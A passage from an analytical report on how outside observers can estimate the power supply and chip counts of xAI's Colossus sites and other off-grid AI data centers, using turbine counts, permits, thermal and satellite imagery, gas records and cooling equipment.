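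In November 2024, TVA approved 150 MW of grid power for the site but did not yet supply it. An April 2025 article in Data Center Dynamics stated that the grid connection had increased to 150 MW that November. An analyst who relied on the article would have credited the site with 150 MW of grid power almost six months too early.

### Fifteen turbines on paper, 35 in the photographs

xAI filled the gap with gas turbines. At least 16 of them, with about 105 MW of capacity, were on the site by June 12, 2024, a week after the announcement, according to a letter to Musk from House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026). The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits, held that temporary turbines didn't need one, Hardiman reported in August 2024 in *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines it wanted to keep.

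On March 31, 2025, photographs taken from a plane for the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents local groups, showed 35 turbines. SELC put their combined capacity at 422 MW. (The House letter dates the growth to 35 between June 2025 and March 2026, which must be a mistake, since the photographs are older.)

xAI's consultant argued that the law allows temporary sources of pollution to stay for up to 364 days without a permit, according to a report quoted by Willison (2025). On that view, the application for 15 turbines was complete and the other 20 didn't belong in it. SELC replied that the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, contains no such exemption for large turbines. Whoever was right, an observer who treated the permit application as an inventory would have missed more than half the turbines.

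### What a thermal image proves

Memphis Mayor Paul Young had said only 15 turbines were in use, and a Chamber official repeated the claim to Inside Climate News (*In South Memphis, Elon Musk’s Colossus Operated Gas Turbines Without Appropriate Permits*). In April 2025, SELC published thermal images, which can show whether a turbine is running when an ordinary photograph can't. In those images, 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off heat, according to Gas Outlook's *xAI data centre emits plumes of pollution, new video shows*.

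A thermal camera detects infrared radiation, which increases with surface temperature. Exhaust leaves a gas turbine at several hundred degrees Celsius and heats the stack, so a running turbine stands out from a cold one. A hot stack is strong evidence that the turbine was burning fuel when the camera passed, or had stopped shortly before, because the metal takes time to cool. For the mayor's figure to be right, 18 other turbines would have had to shut down just before the flight.

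The image shows much less about output. A turbine that idles without generating power still has a hot stack. At higher loads, exhaust temperature doesn't rise in proportion to power, and some turbines hold it nearly constant over part of their range by reducing airflow. To calculate power, an observer would need to know either the turbine's fuel use or both the amount and temperature of its exhaust. A single image also can't show whether a turbine ran for an hour or all week.

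The combined rating of the hot turbines sets an upper limit on their output. At an average of 12 MW each, 33 turbines could produce about 400 MW. The site probably needed less, since 200,000 chips would draw about 270 MW at SemiAnalysis' figure of 1.37 kW for each H100. After subtracting the 8 to 50 MW from the grid, the turbines would have run at 55–67% of their capacity. Spare capacity makes sense for a site with little grid power, because the other turbines can take over if one fails.

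The thermal images showed that far more than 15 turbines were in use. The same arithmetic couldn't have settled the argument over how many were running, because the 15 turbines in the permit application would have been roughly enough. They have a combined capacity of 247 MW and, with the grid connection, could have supplied 255 to 297 MW, about what the site needed.

### Colossus 1 after the substation opened

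On May 5, 2025, MLGW (2025) reported that Colossus 1 was receiving 150 MW, 142 MW through the new substation and 8 MW through the old one. The Greater Memphis Chamber (2025) said that xAI would remove the temporary turbines over the next two months, but that about half of the operating turbines would stay to power the second group of chips until another substation was ready. On May 13, an environmental group filmed large plumes above the turbines with a camera that makes gas visible. Gas Outlook presented the video as evidence that xAI was still burning a lot of gas there, which is consistent with the Chamber's statement.

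The county issued the permit for 15 turbines on July 2, 2025. MLGW had expected to supply a second 150 MW by December, but TVA's board didn't authorize it until February 2026, according to WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants*.

MLGW is a public utility, and reporters have learned more from it than they usually could from a private one. The Daily Memphian's *XAI has been slow to pay MLGW* draws on copies of xAI's electricity bills. MLGW expected those bills to be about $7 million a month, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* (June 2026). A site that draws 150 MW around the clock uses about 110,000 MWh a month, so the price would be about $64 per MWh, which is plausible for a large industrial customer. An analyst could therefore use the bills to estimate the site's grid energy quite well, but they would give no information about its turbines.

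The bills also wouldn't show who uses the chips. In May 2026, xAI agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a competitor. That deal could leave the chips, the meter and the account holder (CTC Property LLC, an xAI subsidiary) unchanged.

### Colossus 2 and half a megawatt of grid power

In early 2025 xAI bought a warehouse on Tulane Road, about eight miles from Colossus 1 and close to the Mississippi border. MLGW received an initial request for 260 MW there and later discussed a range of 260 MW to 1.1 GW, but xAI never filed a final request. On July 22, MLGW (2025) said it supplied about 0.5 MW to the building for general services and no power to the supercomputer.

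The supply was to come from Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile to the south. In May, the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Musk's xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* (2025) disclosed documents in which xAI considered 40 to 90 turbines for its second site. In July, another subsidiary, MZX Tech LLC, bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven. The Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor on xAI, more MLGW customers eligible for cutoff* (2025) reports that the town's mayor acknowledged the purchase and wrote that the plant would probably power the Tulane Road site. Measured AI also quotes a local tax agreement, in force from November 2025, that disclosed supply MLGW's meter had missed. Under the agreement, the plant would grow from over 400 MW to more than 1.2 GW and supply data centers outside Mississippi.

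xAI later opened a second building across the road from the first, on the Mississippi side of the border. Measured AI calls it Colossus 3. It uses the same power plant, and Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 appear to include it.

The plant needed an air permit, but xAI wanted to bring in portable turbines before it had one. It wrote to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) on July 25, 2025, without giving the number or type of turbines. MDEQ agreed four days later that they were exempt. Turbines began to arrive on August 1, and MDEQ then asked xAI's consultant for details. The plaintiffs in a later lawsuit brought by the NAACP, a civil rights organization, obtained this correspondence through public records requests. Much of it appears in the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026).

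The table compares company and state records with outside counts. The records come from the NAACP's notice, the House letter and Cleanview.

| Date | Company and state records | Outside observers | Seen running |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2025 | Plans for 16 turbines, then 17, then 18 | No published count | No image |
| October 31, 2025 | 18 turbines, 354–400 MW | 18 | At least 9 |
| Late January 2026 | 27 turbines, 495 MW | 27 | 15 |
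| April 2026 | 46 turbines | 33 | No image |
| Mid-May 2026 | 57 turbines | 59 | No image |
| June 2026 | 60 turbines, 1,445 MW | No published count | No image |

The counts differed most in April, when the NAACP cited 33 turbines in its lawsuit and MDEQ then confirmed 46. Between March 24 and May 9, the total rose from 27 to 57, so even a careful count could be out of date within two weeks. Cleanview counted 59 turbines in a satellite image from May 13, which was within two of the number in the court records. The company's plans were out of date too. On September 6, 2025, the consultant told MDEQ that xAI planned to have 17 turbines, but a later court exhibit shows that 18 had arrived by August 29.

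### Reading the thermal images of Southaven

The October image showed nine hot turbines, five that generate 16.5 MW each and four that generate about 25 MW each. Together they could produce 183 MW at most. Epoch estimated that Colossus 2 had 239 MW of IT power that month, or 287 to 335 MW of facility power at its usual ratios. The nine turbines could therefore supply 54–64% of the site's capacity. That is near the bottom of the 60–80% that Epoch considers typical, and the image may have missed some running turbines.

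The January images came from a drone. According to Floodlight's *Inside the reporting*, the nonprofit newsroom got the idea from SELC's photographer, who had used a hand-held thermal camera in a plane. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that the drone footage showed 15 of the 27 turbines running. At the fleet's average of about 18 MW each, 15 turbines could produce up to 275 MW.

About ten days earlier, on January 17, Musk had described Colossus 2 as operational and the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". But its 27 turbines had a combined capacity of 495 MW, and the computers had no grid supply. Batteries can add to the turbines' output for only a few hours, so Colossus 2 could not have been running at a gigawatt that month, or even at half a gigawatt for long. Counting the turbines would have given a better estimate of its power than Musk's announcement, which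 may have referred to the capacity xAI was building toward.

### Are turbines on trailers exempt?

MDEQ's exemption covered turbines that stayed on a portable unit such as a flatbed trailer, which made them "mobile", and remained at the site for less than twelve months, which made them "temporary". MDEQ also "implore[d]" xAI to keep emissions low, because the county already had poor air quality. xAI fitted one turbine type with equipment that removes most of the nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and used water to reduce them in another type.

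Critics argue that "mobile" refers to vehicles and other machines whose engines move them, and that putting a generator on a trailer doesn't make it mobile. On January 15, 2026, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule stating that it has treated combustion turbines as stationary sources even when they are portable. MDEQ told Floodlight that the rule left permits to the states and didn't change its decision.

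An expert for the NAACP calculated that the 57 turbines present in May could emit at most about 5,300 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which the NAACP says would make the site the largest source in Mississippi, Tennessee and Arkansas. The permanent plant that xAI plans to build there would have a similar capacity but better emission controls, and xAI's permit application lists its potential emissions as 423 tons a year.

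MDEQ approved that permanent plant in March 2026, with 41 turbines and about 1.2 GW. The permit covered none of the turbines then running, and SELC appealed it in April. The NAACP sued over the temporary turbines the same month and asked for an emergency injunction in May. xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. Its lawyers also told the court that the two buildings held about 550,000 chips. These statements gave details of the cluster's size and power supply that no grid record contained.

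In June the US Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case and end it, arguing that the suit threatened national security. xAI made a similar argument to an appeals court in October, saying that the US military relied on its AI model, Grok, for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The trial judge, Debra Brown, allowed the government to join the case but not to end it by itself (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The government then filed a claim against the NAACP in another attempt to establish its power to end the case, Moltzen reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026).

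On October 30, Judge Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit. She held that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's federally approved air-quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling rejected xAI's main legal argument but didn't decide whether the company had broken the law. Any turbine that had stayed in Southaven since August 2025 would have reached MDEQ's twelve-month limit in August 2026.

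The dispute affects public information about the turbines as well as air quality. A permit application comes with a public notice, a list of equipment and emissions limits. Exempt turbines have none of these, so the public depends on photographs, records requests and lawsuits to learn about them.

### Batteries

xAI has installed large numbers of Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries, at both sites. They smooth the power swings of training jobs, which matters especially in Southaven because there is no grid to absorb them. They also provide backup power, and at Colossus 1 they let xAI reduce its grid demand when TVA asks.

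Measured AI reports that TVA can require xAI to cut its grid demand by 50–80% for two to four hours, perhaps four or five times a year. With a 150 MW connection, that is a cut of 75 to 120 MW. Colossus 1 had 168 Megapacks in May 2025, each storing about 3.9 MWh, which together could replace 120 MW for more than five hours. As in Virginia's load transfers, a steep drop at the grid meter wouldn't mean that the chips had stopped. Critics say xAI could also run its turbines harder during these periods, which would move the pollution to Memphis.

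Published figures for the batteries at Colossus 1 vary widely. The Chamber gave 150 MW in May 2025, while Cleanview gives 324 MW for the 168 Megapacks there that month. These figures probably differ because a Megapack can deliver about 2 MW for two hours or 1 MW for four. For 2026, Cleanview counted 119 Megapacks on satellite images, while Measured AI reports more than 240. xAI may have moved some, or Cleanview may have missed some. Battery capacity shouldn't be counted as part of a site's power supply, because batteries only return energy that came from the grid or the turbines.

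### Reconciling the estimates

Cleanview estimates that Colossus 1 has about 500 MW of supply, while Measured AI estimates nearly 400 MW. They differ mainly over the second substation. Based on satellite images, Cleanview believes the substation is finished, so it counts 300 MW from the grid, plus 198 MW from the 12 turbines still visible in May 2026. Measured AI counts only the first 150 MW from the grid, plus 247 MW from the 15 permitted turbines.

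The power needed by the site's chips gives a rough check on its grid supply. Colossus 1 has more than 300 MW of IT power, so the whole facility needs at least 360 MW at full load. Twelve turbines and 150 MW from the grid would supply only 348 MW. If Cleanview counted the turbines correctly, either the second grid connection is working or xAI never runs the whole site at full power. The second explanation is quite possible, so the best estimate of grid supply in mid-2026 is a range of 150 to 300 MW.

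For Southaven, three similar figures describe different things:

- **1.2 GW** is the capacity of the 41 permitted turbines, none of which had been installed by mid-May 2026.
- **1.3 GW** is Cleanview's estimate for the 59 temporary turbines it saw that month.
- **1,445 MW** is the capacity of 60 temporary turbines in June, based on xAI's own figures.

Adding the first figure to either of the others would count capacity that didn't exist yet. The second and third figures differ by more than one extra turbine can explain, probably because they assume different outputs per turbine. xAI's consultant once gave 400.5 MW for the first 18 turbines and later gave figures that add up to 354 MW.

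Measured AI lists 350,000 chips and 450 MW of IT power for the Tulane Road building. That is 1.3 kW per chip, less than the 1.4 kW rating of a GB300 alone. The 450 MW probably covers only the first two groups of 110,000 chips each, which together use about 430 MW, while the chip count is more recent. At 2 kW each, the 550,000 chips in xAI's court filing would use 1,100 MW. Epoch's estimate for June was 946 MW, which is 14% lower, a difference well within Epoch's stated margin of error.

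The site would need 1,500 to 1,740 MW to run everything at full power, according to Epoch's figures for the end of November. That is more than the turbines could supply in June, so either xAI has added generation since then or it can't run all its chips at full power at once.

### What an analyst with only grid data would have estimated

Suppose an analyst knew the capacity of xAI's grid connections and assumed the data centers had no other power source. To estimate the number of chips in April 2025, shortly before the new substation opened, the analyst would divide 8 to 50 MW by 1.37 kW per H100. For June 2026, the chip type would be less certain, so the analyst might divide by anything from 1.37 kW (H100) to 2.12 kW (GB300). The estimates of total draw for June 2026 assume that all three buildings draw 60–80% of facility capacity.

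| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid supply | 8–50 MW | 150–300 MW |
| Chips the analyst would infer | 6,000–36,000 | 70,000–220,000 |
| Chips installed | About 200,000 | About 770,000 |
| Turbine capacity | 422 MW | About 1,650 MW |
| Likely total draw | About 270 MW | 900–1,400 MW |
| Share of draw the grid could supply | 3–18% | 11–33% |

The error is largest for Colossus 2 alone. Half a megawatt could run about 240 GB300s, but xAI told the court it had about 550,000 chips there.

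xAI's requests to connect to the grid would have been a better guide to the size of its clusters than the power the grid supplied. By spring 2025, xAI had asked for 300 MW at Colossus 1, enough for about 220,000 H100s, and the site ended up with slightly more than 220,000 chips of several types. The range MLGW discussed for Colossus 2, 260 MW to 1.1 GW, was much vaguer, but its upper end was close to what the site needed a year later. Public air-permit files would also have helped, since MDEQ released the draft permit for the 1.2 GW plant in January 2026. SemiAnalysis estimated from the building's floor area that Colossus 2 could exceed 1 GW if xAI added a second story.

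An analyst with only grid data would also have misjudged the timing of xAI's growth. When the substation opened in May 2025, xAI used it to replace turbine power for chips that were already running. The site's grid supply at least tripled, which would have looked like the arrival of a large new cluster. The supply then stayed at 150 MW until at least February 2026, while xAI opened Colossus 2 and installed 495 MW of turbines to power it.

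## Other ways to power a cluster off the grid, and what each leaves visible

xAI was unusual in 2024 for running a cluster on its own turbines, but many developers now plan to do the same. Most want to open sooner. In parts of Northern Virginia, a new data center can wait seven years for a grid connection, as Thomas reports in *Bypassing the Grid*. Thomas, who runs Cleanview, estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centers can earn $10–12 billion a year, so developers will accept costly and inefficient generators if they can open a year or two early. Their choice of power source still changes what outsiders can learn about a site.

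### Three arrangements

**A grid-connected site with its own generators** draws power from both, but the utility's meter records only the site's consumption minus its own generation, so meter data give a minimum for consumption. The interconnection request, the substation and most of the power swings remain visible. Generators synchronized with a large grid hold a steady output, so the grid supplies nearly all of any sudden change in demand. If a cluster averages 130 MW and swings by 50 MW, 80 MW of steady on-site generation would reduce its average at the meter to 50 MW but hardly shrink the swing.

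**A site co-located with an existing power plant** takes electricity before it reaches the plant's grid meter. The load doesn't appear as demand, but the plant delivers less to the grid. Amazon bought a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 2024 and planned to take up to 480 MW this way, about a fifth of the plant's output. The US nuclear regulator publishes every reactor's power level daily. If a reactor ran at full power but delivered 480 MW less than before, the grid operator could be fairly sure the data center was using the difference. FERC rejected part of the plan in November 2024, and the companies later chose an ordinary grid connection. Some developers instead build new plants to power their data centers. *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center* (Patel, 2026) describes a Google site that comes with more than 1 GW of new wind, solar,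 storage and gas.

**An islanded site** has no working grid connection, so it doesn't appear in grid data. Many sites are islanded only temporarily. Meta's data center in El Paso, Texas, will operate without a grid connection for its first five years, after which the local utility will probably seek approval to connect the site's generators. In Bowling Green, Ohio, Meta's islanded plant is within a few hundred feet of a large substation, and the company has promised local officials it will pay for grid upgrades.

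### How much on-site power developers have planned

By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 behind-the-meter gas plants at US data centers, with a combined capacity of over 115 GW, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). The article cites Cleanview's figures of 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction, so about 4% of the planned capacity was running.

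Other trackers give different totals because they count different things. For the research group Global Energy Monitor, Martos counted 189 GW in development in August, including 16.9 GW under construction (*U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*). EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) gives BloombergNEF's US figure as 165 GW and stresses that it isn't a forecast. SemiAnalysis counts only binding equipment orders for behind-the-meter AI power and gets 75 GW, of which developers ordered about 20 GW in the second quarter of 2026. Orders are the best guide to what developers will build, because buyers have committed money.

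The amount of capacity counted as under construction depends on the definition. In June, Cleanview found 1.1 GW of generating equipment under construction, or 7.8 GW if it included plants for data centers that were themselves under construction. In October, Thomas (2026) wrote in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled since June. Four times 1.1 GW is only 4.4 GW, so the November figure of 15.8 GW probably uses a broader definition.

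These lists can also miss plants. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF built an earlier count from permits, news reports and company announcements. That count would have missed any plant that had none of the three. One of the country's largest operating behind-the-meter plants, in West Jordan, Utah, started up with almost no media attention. Cleanview's satellite image from August 2026 shows four finished blocks of gas engines there.

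### Abilene

OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas uses far more grid power than Colossus 2. It connects to ERCOT's grid and also has its own gas plant. According to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, the site's developer, Crusoe, began building the 360 MW plant in December 2024 and finished it in January 2026. The first 200 MW of the data center was running by September 2025, four months before the plant was complete, so the grid probably supplied most of that power.

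Epoch AI's preferred estimate is 147 MW of facility power per building, or about 1,180 MW for the eight buildings Crusoe planned. The ten turbines could supply at most 31% of that. An analyst with only the grid data would therefore underestimate the site's power use at full load by less than a third, but would miss nearly all of the power used at Colossus 2.

The turbines' purpose is less clear. Data Center Dynamics reported that the permit application described them as "primary and backup power", but Crusoe told Floodlight that they would only provide backup. According to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*, the turbines and 62 diesel generators may emit just over 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. If 360 MW of turbines ran around the clock and burned 9,000 British thermal units (Btu), or about 9.5 megajoules, of gas per kilowatt-hour, they would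 emit about 1.66 million tons. Crusoe therefore has permission to run the plant more or less continuously, whatever it intends. Floodlight's thermal images from March 2026 show a turbine in operation, but backup turbines also run during tests.

The permit file only partly identifies the owner. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) form *Change of Name/Ownership* (2025) lists the new owner as the "Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association". That name doesn't identify OpenAI or Oracle, which leases the site, but the contact person has a Crusoe email address.

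The first permits also showed only a small part of the plan. A year after receiving them, the developers applied for 41 more turbines. The same thing happened at Stargate Frontier, another Texas site for OpenAI. Its first permit covered 210 gas engines and 709 MW. The replacement, issued in November 2026, covers 620 engines and 2,582 MW, according to Thomas's *Texas Clears the Way* (2026). Early air permits are therefore better evidence of a site's minimum size than of its final size.

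### The gas a gigawatt burns

A generator's heat rate is the fuel energy it burns for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. At 9,000 Btu per kWh, a plausible figure for the turbines and engines that developers are buying, a 1 GW plant burns

1,000,000 kW × 24 hours × 9,000 Btu/kWh = 216 billion Btu a day.

A cubic foot of pipeline gas contains about 1,037 Btu, so the plant needs roughly 210 million cubic feet a day, which is more than what a million American homes use on average. Supplying that much gas takes a high-pressure pipeline, typically well over a foot in diameter. Delivering it by road would take more than 200 tanker trucks of liquefied gas a day.

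An observer can also estimate power from gas deliveries. If the heat rate could be anywhere from 7,000 to 11,000 Btu per kWh, 210 million cubic feet a day corresponds to 0.8 to 1.3 GW. That uncertainty is about the same as Epoch AI's usual margin of error.

The gas may be delivered to a different site from the computers, where an observer who checked only the data center's own gas supply would miss it. Cleanview notes that the Colossus 2 data center has only a small domestic gas line, because its turbines are at a separate power plant in Southaven. At full output, the 1.3 GW of turbines there in May 2026 would burn about 270 million cubic feet of gas a day.

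Gas records can't replace an electricity meter for detecting training. Pipeline operators report hourly or daily volumes, and the gas already in the pipe evens out short changes in demand. The records would show a week-long shutdown but not a power swing every few seconds.

### Which records would show the plant

Several US records would show a gas plant of this size, though each has gaps.

| Record | What it can show | Threshold or gap | Usual timing |
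|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate pipeline postings | Gas scheduled for each delivery point | Excludes pipelines within one state | Daily |
| Pipeline approvals | Route, capacity, sometimes the customer | Small branch lines may need no separate application | Months or years before gas flows |
| State air permits | Number, model and hours of generators | Smaller sources get less review and often no public notice | Weeks to months before operation |
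| Federal generator survey | Capacity, fuel and location of each generator | At least 1 MW, with a grid connection | About two months later |
| Federal emissions monitoring | Hourly emissions and output | Generally units above 25 MW that sell electricity | Quarterly |

The pipeline postings would be the most useful because they show actual use, not just plans. But they are weakest in Texas, where many pipelines never cross a state border. In 2008, FERC tried to make large pipelines within a state post their daily flows too, but a federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2011. Even a proposed pipeline can provide information about a site. New Mexico blocked one that would have supplied Project Jupiter, another Stargate site, and the decision revealed both the planned fuel source and a likely delay.

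The federal generator survey covers only plants that can exchange power with the grid, so it leaves out a fully islanded plant, just as ERCOT's request process leaves out the data center. The emissions data would also miss many on-site plants because their generating units are too small. Southaven's smaller turbines produce 16.5 MW each, and a gas engine produces only 2 to 5 MW.

That leaves air permits as the most dependable public record. Floodlight found that at least 38 Texas data centers have received minor permits for on-site generators since 2024. These permits require no public notice, and a woman who lives beside the Abilene site learned of OpenAI's plans only after construction had begun. More than half of the 38 estimated their emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx) at just below the level that would require more review. One near San Antonio received permission to emit 99.8 tons a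 year, just under the 100-ton threshold.

The amount of generating capacity that can stay under 100 tons a year depends on the equipment. The permanent plant xAI plans in Southaven could emit 423 tons a year from 1.2 GW, and at that rate 100 tons would cover about 280 MW. At the maximum rate the NAACP's expert calculated for the temporary turbines, 100 tons would cover only about 25 MW. Better emission controls reduce pollution for neighbors, but they also let a much larger plant qualify for a lighter permit.

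Permits can also be approved quickly. On December 23, a company applied to install 206 gas generators totaling 519 MW at a data center outside San Antonio, and TCEQ approved them 22 days later, according to Route Fifty's *In the West Texas oil patch, companies plan gas power plants* (2026). Ohio now has a 45-day approval process for behind-the-meter plants, with no public notice or hearing. In both states, a researcher who searches the files every few months might not find a plant until construction has started.

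### Comparing power sources

Gas dominates current US plans, but a developer or a government could use other sources. The table compares them for a site of about 1 GW. The figures for coal, hydropower and nuclear plants are typical values, not measurements at AI sites.

| Source | Fuel supply | Heat and emissions | Equipment | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | About 210 million cubic feet a day | Hot exhaust, CO₂ and NOx | A few manufacturers, with multi-year waits for the largest models | Weeks for mobile units; 13 months for 360 MW at Abilene |
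| Gas engines | Similar | Similar, from hundreds of stacks | Hundreds of 2–5 MW units | Around a year of deliveries for 2 GW |
| Fuel cells | Somewhat less gas | CO₂ and heat, but little NOx | One dominant supplier | Depends on factory output |
| Captive coal plant | About 12,000 tons a day | Large plume, CO₂, sulfur dioxide, ash | Already present at some factories | None if it exists; several years if new |
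| Hydropower | River flow | No exhaust | Dam, turbines, power lines | None if it exists; often a decade if new |
| Nuclear reactor | A few truckloads of fuel a year | About 2 GW of waste heat, no exhaust | Specialized parts under strict controls | None if it exists; often a decade if new |
| Power diverted from a factory | Same as before | Little change in total | No new generators | Only the time to build the data center |

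Equipment orders could reveal a large gas or fuel-cell plant before it has a permit. Five manufacturers account for 94% of the permitted capacity that Thomas traced, and public companies often have to disclose large purchases. SpaceX disclosed in its S-1 a deal to buy mobile turbines for about $2 billion. But buyers don't always say where the equipment will go. Crusoe ordered 29 turbines from GE Vernova without specifying a site, and Cleanview inferred from their combined capacity that most were probably for Abilene. Orders are even harder to follow in the second-hand market, where one supplier, ProEnergy, turns old Boeing 747 engines into 50 MW generators.

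Fuel cells convert gas to electricity without burning it. Their main supplier, Bloom Energy, could make about 1 GW a year in mid-2026, so the 2.45 GW planned for Project Jupiter would take more than two years to make at that rate. The finished plant would emit about 92% less NOx than turbines, but such a large order would be hard to miss in the company's accounts.

Power diverted from a factory is the hardest to detect because it may require no new generators or fuel. Aluminum smelters are the clearest example, since some have their own coal or hydroelectric plants. Making a ton of aluminum takes about 14 MWh, so a smelter that gave up 500 MW for a year would produce roughly 310,000 fewer tons, enough for its customers and market analysts to notice. If the smelter had already closed, though, production wouldn't fall, and an observer would have to notice that the power plant was still running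 or that someone had installed cooling equipment for computers.

Solar panels with batteries would leave no evidence of fuel or exhaust. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) argues that they suit training, because a run lasts months and the site can be wherever sunlight is plentiful. But a solar farm in a sunny region would need about 4 GW of panels to average 1 GW, and those panels would cover around 100 square kilometers.

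### Nitrogen dioxide seen from space

Gas turbines produce nitrogen oxides, and satellites can measure one of them, nitrogen dioxide (NO₂), by the sunlight it absorbs. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) detected and measured emissions from the Southaven plant with TEMPO, a NASA instrument that scans the United States hourly during daylight. Each of its pixels covers about 2 by 4.5 kilometers. The TVA has a 200 MW gas plant nearby, so an analyst would have to separate the two plants' emissions. Images from other satellites can help. *Detecting nitrogen dioxide from power plants with Sentinel-2* (2024) describes images with pixels of 10 to 60 meters, fine enough to trace a strong plume to a particular plant.

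The Southaven result might not carry over to cleaner plants. The NAACP's maximum estimate for the temporary turbines, 5,300 tons of NOx a year, is about 550 kilograms an hour. The permanent plant's limit of 423 tons a year is about 44 kilograms an hour. Atmospheric scientists estimate that TROPOMI, an older European instrument that measures the same gas as TEMPO, can detect a single power plant emitting roughly 400 kilograms an hour, or about 100 in ideal conditions. By those limits, the temporary turbines would have been detectable near full output, but the permanent plant would not. TEMPO may do better over the United States because it observes more often.

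A rate of 100 kilograms an hour corresponds to about 240 MW of the temporary turbines but 2.7 GW of the permanent ones. Fuel cells would be even harder to detect.

A similar attempt at Colossus 1 gave weaker results. University of Tennessee researchers compared satellite data from before and after June 2024 for TIME. Average NO₂ in South Memphis rose by only 3%, although peak levels immediately around the site rose by 79%. Weather and traffic could account for a 3% change, and a peak can depend on a few unusual days. The figures are consistent with a new gas plant at the site, but the researchers already knew where to look. In an industrial part of a city, the figures alone wouldn't have been enough to find the plant.

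### Heat from the chips

Chips give off the same heat whether their power comes from the grid, an on-site turbine or a dam. They do no mechanical work and store almost no energy, so practically all the electricity they use turns into heat.

Generating the power on site adds heat. One kilowatt-hour is 3,412 Btu, so a plant with a heat rate of 9,000 Btu per kWh turns only 38% of its fuel into electricity. To supply 1 GW, it burns fuel at a rate of 2.6 GW and releases 1.6 GW as waste heat, mostly in its exhaust. The data center releases the other 1 GW. An islanded gas-powered site therefore gives off more than two and a half times as much heat as a grid-powered one of the same size.

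Measuring that heat from orbit is harder. Abilene has about 4 million square feet of buildings, so at 1,180 MW it would release over 3,000 watts per square meter of building, about three times the strength of direct midday sunlight. But fans carry most of the heat away in the air, and cooling towers carry much of it away as water vapor, so the roofs don't get correspondingly hot. The thermal sensors on the public Landsat satellites have pixels about 100 meters wide, which can blend a building with the ground around it. No one appears to have published a detection limit for data centers.

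Scher and Thiergart suggest looking at how steady a building's temperature is. A data center that runs around the clock may stay within a narrow range all day, while an ordinary building warms and cools. They consider thermal imaging feasible within a year but doubt that satellites could distinguish AI data centers from others. Steady heat would indicate that the equipment was running, but it would reveal little about how much power the equipment drew or what it was used for.

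### Estimating power from fans

Epoch AI avoids the problem of measuring heat by measuring the equipment that removes it. Analysts use satellite images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less to identify the type of cooling unit, then count the units and their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove. The formula is:

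IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch then uses its usual peak PUE to convert the result to facility power. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 MW.

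Such close agreement isn't typical. The product specifications suggest that real capacity could be half or twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch could check the estimate against another figure, such as one based on the number of chips, the estimate was 77% to 118% of that figure. Epoch had used some of these comparisons to adjust the model, so it would probably be somewhat less accurate at a new site. Epoch's usual margin, a factor of 1.4, is a safer guide.

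Analysts can make larger errors if they misidentify the equipment. Epoch's cooling-tower model once gave 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which need a different model. The method doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of chips.

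Epoch's database also probably still lacks more than half of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch relies heavily on news, permits and company statements to find sites. To recognize an AI data center in an image, it looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup diesel generators and a substation. An islanded site might have no substation, and its gas engines could replace the diesel generators. An analyst could mistake the site and the power plant next door for a factory with its own power supply. The cooling equipment would then be the main clue that the site contained computers.

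### Why islanded generators struggle with training

A large grid absorbs a training job's swings in demand because thousands of generators share each change. On an off-grid site, a few turbines must handle every swing. When demand rises, the extra power first comes from the energy stored in the turbines' spinning parts, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Their governors then increase the fuel supply. *Profile Screening and Frequency-Secure Operating Limit Derivation for Data Center Microgrids* (2026) identifies inertia, governors and spare capacity among the limits on how large a swing such a plant can tolerate.

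The initial rate of frequency change is

swing × 60 Hz / (2 × H × generating capacity),

where H is the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply the plant's full output. Suppose 250 MW of turbines with an H of 3 seconds power 100,000 H100s whose draw suddenly changes by 50 MW. The frequency would start to change by 2 Hz per second, twice the limit that the Irish and British grids generally use. With ordinary governor settings, it would settle about 0.6 Hz from normal. The same swing would move the Eastern Interconnection by about 0.0016 Hz, or almost 400 times less.

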